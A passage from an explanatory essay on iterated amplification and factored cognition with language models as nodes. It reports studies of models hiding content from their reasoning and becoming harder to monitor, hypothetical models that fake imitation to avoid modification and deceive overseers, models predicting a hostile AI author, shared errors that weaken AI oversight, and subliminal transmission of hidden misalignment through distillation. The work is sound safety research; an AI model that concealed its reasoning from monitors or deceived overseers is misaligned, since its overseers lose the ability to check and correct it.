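The first premise, that the model writes its steps down, is much weaker now than it looked in 2022, when GPT-3 could barely evaluate a nested sum without doing so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

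One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

The increase also came sooner than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares Astra with a prediction based on models up to April 2026. The median forecast was that models could exceed 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was already at about 30 minutes in September 2026, on tasks that included puzzles and causal reasoning as well as maths. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so those 10 can barely measure further improvement.

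Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better prediction lowers this number. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity improved reasoning without written steps, as did some changes of architecture. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this link and asks all leading developers to publish both measures. Better pretraining also allowed researchers to build amplification from prompts, so the progress that made models usable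 as its parts has also made their reasoning harder to see.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. AISI tested this control by explicitly telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

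OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but the drop is harder to interpret if any of the flags depended on the model's reasoning, which now reveals less.

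For factored cognition, these results affect how much reasoning a single node can do out of view. In Ought's original thought experiment, each worker had 15 minutes. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without writing anything could do a worker's whole job in one call and return only the answer. People could still see the call's input and output. To check the reasoning in between, they would have to redo the work themselves or split the question further, though the model might not need the smaller steps to reach its answer.

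## A language model in the place of the human in HCH

If a node can do much of its thinking out of sight, confidence in the tree must depend largely on who or what is doing that thinking. In HCH, that is a person, copied as many times as necessary. A language model can replace the person without changing the tree's structure, but the reasons for trusting the person don't automatically apply to the model.

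### What the argument asks of a node

Christiano described a version of HCH that someone could build with any prediction algorithm, P:

HCHᴾ = P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ

In HCHᴾ, each call predicts one person's reply to one question, and further calls supply the subanswers. This differs from asking P to guess, in one step, what the ideal HCH would answer. At best, the system would be as capable as P and also reflect the person's considered judgment, at least if the person is prudent. Christiano saw a tension between these two goals, because a more guarded person makes the system more likely to respect that person's interests but also less capable.

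Why such a tree would be safe depends on what kind of person we imagine in it. The simplest case is a hired worker who means well, reasons with ordinary human concepts and communicates in plain language that others can monitor. But a tree of such workers, despite their good intentions, might still hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident.

A second picture replaces the worker with a lookup table. A team of safety researchers fills the table with 100 million possible questions, each with its subquestions and a few lines of code for combining the answers. In a third picture, the team writes a manual and trains the worker to follow it. The worker can then handle a misspelled question that the table could not. Both pictures depend on the team's preparation for safety, so the team has to anticipate how reasoning can go wrong, which using people was partly meant to avoid.

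Taken together, the argument needs a node with four properties:

1. It means well, in the sense that it tries to give the answer the asker would want.
2. It is competent enough to delegate, which includes asking for what it needs and making sense of the replies.
3. It recognises questions it should not answer and messages it should not pass on.
4. It stays sound on unusual inputs. A large tree will produce questions that nobody has ever asked a person.

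The four don't all need the same level of assurance. A comment under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* distinguishes two ways a node can fail at corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct or stop it. The node may be bad at keeping people in control, or it may be aiming at something bad. Amplification can tolerate occasional failures of competence, but it needs a guarantee about intent even in the worst case. Allowing only a small set of simple questions can bring a node closer to that guarantee by leaving less room for strange inputs, but the node then knows less about the problem and will often be less useful.

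A recent model can probably do a worker's whole task in one call, so competence is no longer the main obstacle, although splitting a task well is a separate skill. The other three properties are harder to establish.

### Whom a base model imitates

Developers train a base model on text by millions of authors, without instructing it to write as any particular one. An influential comparison is to a simulator. The laws of physics apply equally to a falling rock and to a person with plans, but the person's aims are not part of those laws. Similarly, a base model can continue the words of a character with goals, then drop that character when the scene changes. Training rewards realistic continuations, so if the likely author of a passage would get tunnel costs wrong, the best prediction gets them wrong too.

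*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) examines what this means for safety. It compares the procedure that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt gives the model only the information that this camera recorded certain words. The model infers what sort of world and author would have produced them and continues the text accordingly. Users can therefore supply text, but not facts about its author. For example, the prompt "The following was written by a careful and honest engineer" is evidence that somebody wrote that sentence. Careful and honest engineers seldom write such sentences, so it may be weak evidence that one wrote the text that follows.

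Small changes to a prompt can substantially change a model's output. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" in front, naming a research organisation, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The added words changed the kind of document the model was continuing without bringing it any closer to a solution. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, so the example only suggests how a base model would behave.

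Every node in a tree gets a new prompt, and so possibly a new author. In probabilities,

p(author | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | author) × p(author)

Suppose the introduction to each prompt makes a conscientious transit planner 20 times as likely as a manipulative political consultant. Two levels down, a node receives the subquestion "What would make the residents stop objecting?" If that wording is 50 times as common in the consultant's documents as in the planner's, the odds are now 5 to 2 in favour of the consultant. A longer introduction would help, but the question would still count as evidence about the character. A real planner may find the same question distasteful, but reading it doesn't change who she is.

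To test how closely a model can imitate people, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real respondents to American surveys. Its answers reproduced many of the patterns found in the corresponding groups. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked models to play the participants in well-known experiments, a method they called Turing Experiments. Recent models reproduced the established findings on dividing money, reading confusing sentences and obeying orders to give electric shocks. But in a test of the wisdom of crowds, in which people guess obscure quantities, some models, including GPT-4, gave their simulated participants far more accurate answers than people give. The researchers called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

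These results concern groups, and a model can get the spread of opinion among suburban commuters right while still being a poor guide to what one particular planner would say. Hyper-accuracy shows that the model's own knowledge leaks into its portrayal of a person. The planner would be glad of correct figures from a node, but a safety argument based on faithful imitation can't ignore the places where the imitation fails.

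### When the likely author is another AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model predicting text written by an AI system. They had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then prompted it, in effect, to name the author. The output was "an AI writer". When the prompt came before the article, the output named someone called Sophia. The fine-tuning may have encouraged the first answer, but inferring an AI author is reasonable, and they give two reasons why it should become more common. The share of AI-written text in training data will grow, and as AI systems improve, they will more often be the best explanation for good work. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine.

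A language model in the place of the human becomes dangerous if it predicts what a hostile AI would write. Suppose a prompt implies that researchers have just solved a very hard problem. The model might assign a one-in-a-million probability to people having solved it by the stated date, and a one-in-10,000 probability to a hostile AI already existing and faking exactly this document. By these estimates, the hostile AI is 100 times as likely to be the source. Adding endorsements and news reports to the prompt does not help, because such an AI could fake those as well. Even a model that is not superhuman could be dangerous, because its best guess at what a manipulative AI would write may be manipulative enough to cause harm.

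Hubinger and colleagues consider avoiding this problem by splitting research into many short predictions that run in parallel, as in HCH. Each node would do a small amount of ordinary work that any capable person might have done, so no single prompt would be improbable. The approach runs into trouble when one prediction becomes the input to another. A planner who receives ten polished reports within seconds of asking is in a situation that no human office has produced, and the natural explanation is that an AI wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this "effectively rules out most factored cognition" for predictive models.

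The risk grows with the size of the tree. If each call independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, about 100 of the million workers at the bottom of Ought's imagined tree would do so. If it were instead already fixed whether the model imitates a person or the AI, every call would imitate the same one, and the risk would not grow with the number of calls.

The argument depends on the assumption that the model treats its prompt as evidence about the whole world, including the chance of hidden AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as one hypothesis among several. A designer could also drop the pretence of a human office and state in the prompt that the model is one call in a tree of AI calls. The output would then depend on the model's prediction of how an AI in that position would behave. Hubinger and colleagues discuss steering a model towards worlds with well-behaved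 AIs, but mainly as a fallback, since it requires some idea of how to build such AIs.

Other remedies change the training data. Developers could use only text from before AI systems wrote much of it, but they would lose everything more recent. Or they could filter out AI-written text, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. A few missed documents would be enough to keep the model from learning this, and an AI could still deliberately influence the data through human writers.

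### The argument that imitating people is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) observes that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would be a terrible and easily detected imitation of a person, so training a system to imitate people well pushes it away from such behaviour.

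Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, two of which bear directly on the nodes of an HCH tree. One is that a model might come to treat its text as the story of a superintelligent AI and follow the story to its end. They reply that a person writing such a story can describe a takeover in general terms but doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that person would contain no workable plan. The other is that a model able to simulate human planning must contain some planning machinery, which might begin to plan for itself. They reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out, and that the model has to imitate only human planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy".

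Much of the disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues stems from differences in the training data. Cohen and Hutter assume a learner trained on human actions, while a language model is trained on web text that includes machine output. A model trained on both human and machine text can portray an AI without failing at its task.

Critics have also pointed out that there is no record of how people behave when they suddenly gain the power to dominate everyone else. Some people would surely use it, and the training data can't show that a model imitating people would decline to. One critic still thinks imitation is probably safe, because it is unlikely to give a system that much power. This is a sensible reply for a single imitator, but it is less reassuring for HCH, which arranges many imitators in a tree to reach abilities that no person has.

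*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a mathematical result that comes closer to the guarantee required for the argument on unusual inputs. It studies an imitator that learns from scratch and can ask its demonstrator what to do. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. Requests for help also quickly become rare. A pretrained model has no single demonstrator and nobody to ask about a strange subquestion. Engineers could send unfamiliar questions to a person, but if one call in a thousand needed help, that person would get a thousand questions from a tree with a million calls.

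### Assistant models as nodes

An assistant model is less likely to change character from one prompt to the next. Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference with two measures of distance between the distribution of human text, H, and the model's distribution, M:

D(H‖M) = Σ H(x) log [H(x) / M(x)]

D(M‖H) = Σ M(x) log [M(x) / H(x)]

Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for giving little probability to something people do write. The model therefore learns to spread its probability widely, and it sometimes writes things that no person would. Training on human approval is closer to penalizing the model for writing things people would not, which favors a narrow range of approved answers.

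This steadiness is useful in a node because an odd question is less likely to make the model imitate an odd author. But a model trained to avoid harm may also refuse innocent requests, and the node above then has to make up for each missing answer. It is harder to prevent the model from answering harmful requests. "Which station is most crowded at half past eight?" is a normal question for a planner and a useful one for an attacker. An assistant that could see the whole conversation might tell the two apart, but a worker in factored cognition sees only the subquestion. This isolation protects the worker from bias but also hides the reason for refusing.

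An assistant is steadier, but it also no longer imitates any particular trusted person. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that such a model is still a predictor, with a condition like "a very helpful AI wrote this" built into its weights. Even then, training may not determine which condition it has learned, since "an AI pretending to be helpful wrote this" could earn exactly the same reward. Alternatively, training may turn the predictor into an agent with its own aims, which changing the prompt might not change. Imitation does not settle whether such a model honestly reports what it believes.

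The argument that imitation is safe gives little reason to trust an assistant just because it began as an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. Ziegler and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with GPT-2. The paper shows that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

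On a less demanding view of nodes, an amplified assistant should reason in ways the planner considers safe and substantially helpful, but it need not reason like her or reach her conclusions. Each node then must be better than no help and must not actively sabotage the work. The designers provide the rest of the safety by carefully deciding how the nodes act together. Many useful systems meet this standard, including Ought's Elicit.

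That is a good reason to use imperfect models as nodes, especially where a person can check the result, but a weaker reason to trust a very large tree. A node that helps on most questions may still do harm on the rest. Other nodes can correct these failures if they are scattered, but the nodes of a tree are usually copies of one model, so they may fail on the same questions.

### Mistakes that copies share

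Suppose five nodes each answer the same yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If the nodes always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single node. In an intermediate case, 10% of questions mislead every node, and on the rest each node errs independently one time in nine, so each node is still wrong 20% of the time overall.

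| Errors of the five nodes | Two given nodes both wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 5.8% |
| Half shared by all | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

In the middle case, a thousand nodes would do hardly any better than five, because the majority is always wrong on the 10% of questions that mislead every node.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge false claims. If they wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same one is

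p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With both rates at 20% this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ, and the middle row of the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes. The example gives a similar figure. By a standard formula, n equally correlated votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about two for nine votes at a correlation of 0.44. Adding more votes could never raise this above about 2.3.

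HCH has this weakness even with a human in it, since copies of one planner share her blind spots. An organisation can deal with that by hiring a second planner who trained elsewhere. The equivalent for a tree is to use models from several companies, but the evidence suggests that this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. In one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of those they both missed. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

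The legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models alone can't explain the majority's low score, because fifteen voters who were each right only 75% of the time, but who erred independently, would get a majority for the right answer on about 98% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that models from different companies shared confident errors, but its test was small and the result was not statistically significant.

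Models that share errors are also poor checkers of each other's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) separates similarity from accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Its measure counts only agreement beyond that level and takes into account which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. Nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

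A node that reads subanswers from its own copies is in the same position as that judge, except that the copies are as similar to it as a model can be. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Better models will make fewer errors, but the other nodes may miss a larger share of them.

In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, choosing a checker from another model family reduced the correlation between the two models' errors. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is because, by their formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the two models' error rates account for the rest. A designer who can choose only one improvement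 may do better with a more accurate checker than with one less similar to the model it checks.

They also propose a check that doesn't require the correct answer. The program asks two nodes whether the metro would cost more than the buses over 30 years, and separately whether it would cost less. If both nodes say yes to both questions, they share at least one error, and the program can flag it. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. Models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the check finds the fewest errors in the models that a designer would most want to use.

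## Training a model on the answers of its amplified self

Running a tree of nodes doesn't change the model inside it, so a separate step, distillation, updates the model by training it on the tree's answers. In 2018, distillation was also part of the safety argument, because a narrow copy of a trusted process should itself be trustworthy.

### The argument by induction

The argument has the form of a proof by induction:

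1. X(0) is trustworthy.
2. If X(n) is trustworthy, so is Amplify(H, X(n)).
3. If Amplify(H, X(n)) is trustworthy, so is X(n+1), which engineers train to copy its answers.

If all three hold, every later X is trustworthy too, however capable it becomes. But if each round independently has a 1% chance of losing something that matters, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without such a loss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

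*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, accepts this worry about imitation. It says that imitation mainly gets the new model started and that most of the guarantee comes from audits. Engineers make X(n+1) stronger than X(n) but much weaker than the amplified X(n), so the amplified system can question the new model about its reasoning in great depth. These audits are rare because they take a lot of resources, but they happen at random and carry heavy penalties for anything subversive. The FAQ acknowledges that there is no guarantee that the model's explanations match its actual reasoning.

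It also requires each round to preserve corrigibility instead of alignment, and describes corrigibility as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible model would want to become more corrigible, in which case repetition might repair errors. He agreed that this could be wrong.

For the induction to work, "trustworthy" must also cover how a model judges its successor, and how that successor will judge the next. Armstrong disagreed with Christiano about the value of such a concept. One danger is that a definition strong enough to hold through every round would already include everything people want from the system, so the induction would add nothing.

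### Hubinger's objection and remedy

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates two questions. Outer alignment asks whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective. Inner alignment asks whether the trained model does pursue it. In imitative amplification, the objective is to match the amplified system's answers, so the loss on a question q with answer a is

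loss = −log M(a|q)

where M is the model in training. The loss depends only on the answers. One model might give a certain tunnel cost because the amplified planner would conclude the same. Another might give that figure because matching it keeps the engineers from changing the model, and act differently once it can do so safely. If the two models assign the same probabilities on every training question, their losses are equal, so even a perfect score doesn't establish the third step of the induction. A perfect imitator on all possible inputs would have to behave like HCH, but training it would take unlimited data, time and model size.

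As a remedy, Hubinger analyses imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. M learns to imitate a person helped by an earlier version of the model. Before the engineers change the version that supplies the answers, a person with access to a previous version inspects M for deception and other catastrophic behaviour. This person uses transparency tools, which examine the inside of the network, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. If M fails, the engineers can try to fix the problem or look for another approach.

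This schedule ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any system M has learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks the method needs such compression to compete with other kinds of training. Even a model weaker than its overseer might hide deception from it. It may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the output's consequences.

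*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* says that whether distillation works is "more an empirical fact than a theoretical one". Unlike the toy networks of 2018, pretrained models have recognisable habits and preferences, so researchers could begin to measure which of these a distilled copy keeps.

### Distilling a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, distilled the effect of a prompt. They wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, about 4,600 words in all. A base model has to read this prompt again for every new conversation, which takes up space and computation. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there:

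L(θ) = D( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model being trained, and D is the distance measure Hubinger and colleagues used to compare human text with a model's.

For one round, Askell and colleagues placed the prompt before a passage of ordinary web text or a question from the Stack Exchange websites. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, on the combined text and stored its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position. They then fine-tuned a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

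Fine-tuning a model directly on the prompt would have a different effect from giving it the prompt as context. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list would instead teach the model that such lists are common, without making it begin its next text with 64.

The distilled models reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Paid testers preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the distilled version was slightly worse. The largest model learns from its own predictions under better conditions, which is nearly the purest form of distillation. The method needs no correct answers, but people influence the result only by writing the prompt, and a prompt like this one mostly changes the model's manner. Askell and colleagues thought that prompting might never take a model beyond the performance shown in its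 training data. They suggested repeating the process, but they expected this to produce something like a long-term memory, not growing skill.

### Training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", does increase skill. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one round goes like this:

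1. The model reads ten worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 questions.
2. The program keeps the reasoning wherever the answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model missed, the program reveals the correct choice and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model now reaches that choice, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept. The resulting model writes the reasoning for the next round.

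Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so only the training data carries progress from one round to the next. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. With STaR it reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

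The arithmetic results resemble those from the 2018 permutation task. Without hints, the model generally had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it could add longer ones. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round.

The program checks only the final answer against the answer key, so it can keep unsound reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-choice questions, always answers those correctly, and guesses on the rest. It gets 40% right through reasoning and another 12% by luck, so 23% of the reasoning the program keeps is unsound. On yes-or-no questions the figure would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues call this an open problem. They also found that sampling more varied reasoning made it worse, because more bad chains of reasoning ended in a correct answer.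 The hints create a related problem, since they train the model on justifications it found by working backwards from the answer.

Iterated amplification was meant to work without an answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that STaR could do so by accepting the majority answer from many samples as correct. But if the model makes the same mistake in most samples, training will reinforce it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

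Training in STaR approximates the gradient of the expected number of correct answers:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

For each question x, the model samples reasoning r and an answer ŷ. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answer matches the answer key y and 0 otherwise, so training makes reasoning that led to a matching answer more likely and discards the rest. This is a simple form of the reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning models. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI attributed most of the gains of its early reasoning models, the o-series, to lengthening chains of thought and improving them with reinforcement learning.

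Training a model on its own successful reasoning resembles iterated amplification. A model gives better answers when it reasons at length than when it answers at once, much as the model in iterated amplification does better with help. Training on the successful attempts produces a better model, which then makes better attempts. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that heavy use of inference computation during training could lead to "recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification".

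| | Iterated amplification | Context distillation | STaR | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | H with copies of X | A prompt | Written reasoning and hints | Long written reasoning |
| Outside answer key | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output after training | The answer alone | Text as if prompted | Reasoning, then the answer | Reasoning, then the answer |

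The differences matter more for safety than for skill. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, H's choices about splitting and combining define a good answer. When answers are checkable, a program sets that standard instead, and any reasoning that reaches the right result earns the reward. Because this is supervision by outcome, the case for trusting a narrow copy of a careful process does not apply. The method is also limited to tasks such as maths and code, where a program can check the answer. For the choice between a metro and buses, developers would have to base the reward on the judgment of a person or another model, and Wei Dai's objection about exploitable judges would apply again.

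### What else a student copies

Distillation can pass on traits that the training examples don't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning, in work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In one set of experiments, a system prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and the teacher then continues random sequences of numbers. A filter removes any output that isn't purely numerical. A student, initially a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The original experiments also transmitted traits, including misalignment, through code and written reasoning.

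The effect also appears in open models, but not consistently. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), each student trained on 10,000 examples. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, students based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, students named those animals less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A classifier trained to distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's sequences from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

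Shared weights help to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small amount of training moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J describe how the outputs on some set of inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two movements is

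Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. A small enough step of imitation therefore never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, even if the examples contain only numbers. The result covers only a single small step, so it doesn't rule out the exceptions in Qwen and Ministral.

This can help or hurt the induction. The student may inherit a trustworthy teacher's dispositions even if the training answers never display them. It may also inherit a hidden flaw, and someone who reads every training answer may find nothing wrong. This danger applies directly to a system built from copies of one pretrained model.

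The original experiments suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model or closely resemble each other. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that sharing a base model greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the animal's probability rose among those students.

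| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning even when they trained all of a model's weights, although some researchers had attributed it to a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. It also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. Filtering the text is less useful there because the preference is in the probabilities.

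They also varied the documents that gave a teacher its preference for bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but its students picked up much less of the bias. Two teachers can therefore behave similarly in a test but pass on different amounts of a trait.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the distillation ten times, with no amplification in between. A fine-tuned teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers the previous generation had produced. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after one step and 21.1% after ten. The unaltered model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three chains used teachers chosen because many of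 their outputs passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical. Still, the decline slowed, which suggests distillation alone may take a long time to remove an unwanted trait.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in eight new tasks and presents a method that can detect and prevent it without harming task performance. Filtering by meaning looks less promising, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits survive paraphrasing and can even pass through text that contradicts them.

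The checks Hubinger proposed would have to look inside the model. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, so a behavioural test would have missed its preference for them. Its internal states still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. When the difference between a student's internal states and the base model's was added to an untouched copy of the base model, the copy mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, also without the system prompt. The internal test detected the preference, but Vo and colleagues had built it from teachers they knew preferred owls. An overseer looking for an unknown flaw would have no such teachers to compare.

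## Models that criticise answers, including their own

Hubinger's overseer looks for flaws inside the network. A more ordinary check is to have a model criticise the answer and a person decide whether the criticism holds. If a model recommends building the metro, its critic might write that the cost estimate leaves out the depot. A planner can confirm that in a minute, even if she would not have noticed the omission herself.

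A critique of this kind is the first step in two larger schemes. In debate, it is Bob's opening reply to Alice. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train models to help people evaluate answers, then use the assisted evaluations to train a more capable model. They then repeat the process, with the assistants' work as the next thing to evaluate.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built such a critic at OpenAI and described it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They justify it with the same comparison to complexity classes that Irving and colleagues had used for debate. A critique corresponds to the opponent's first reply in a debate, and a critic of critics would add another reply. The person only has to recognise a flaw when the critic points to it, rather than find it themselves.

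### Six tasks for one model

Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models on six tasks at once.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | A question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | A question and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? |
| Critique | A question and an answer | A description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | A question, an answer and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
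| Conditional refinement | A question, an answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
| Direct refinement | A question and an answer | A better answer |

Most of the questions asked for a summary of one aspect of a passage. One passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve". An answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined answer adds this.

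Paid labellers wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The training data also contained over 15,000 human critiques and over 40,000 judgments on whether a critique was helpful. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models of different ability to imitate the labellers, without reinforcement learning. Each model uses the same weights to answer and to criticise, so anything it can use to write an answer is also available when it criticises one.

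### Help for the people who check

To test whether the critiques were useful, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those without help, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

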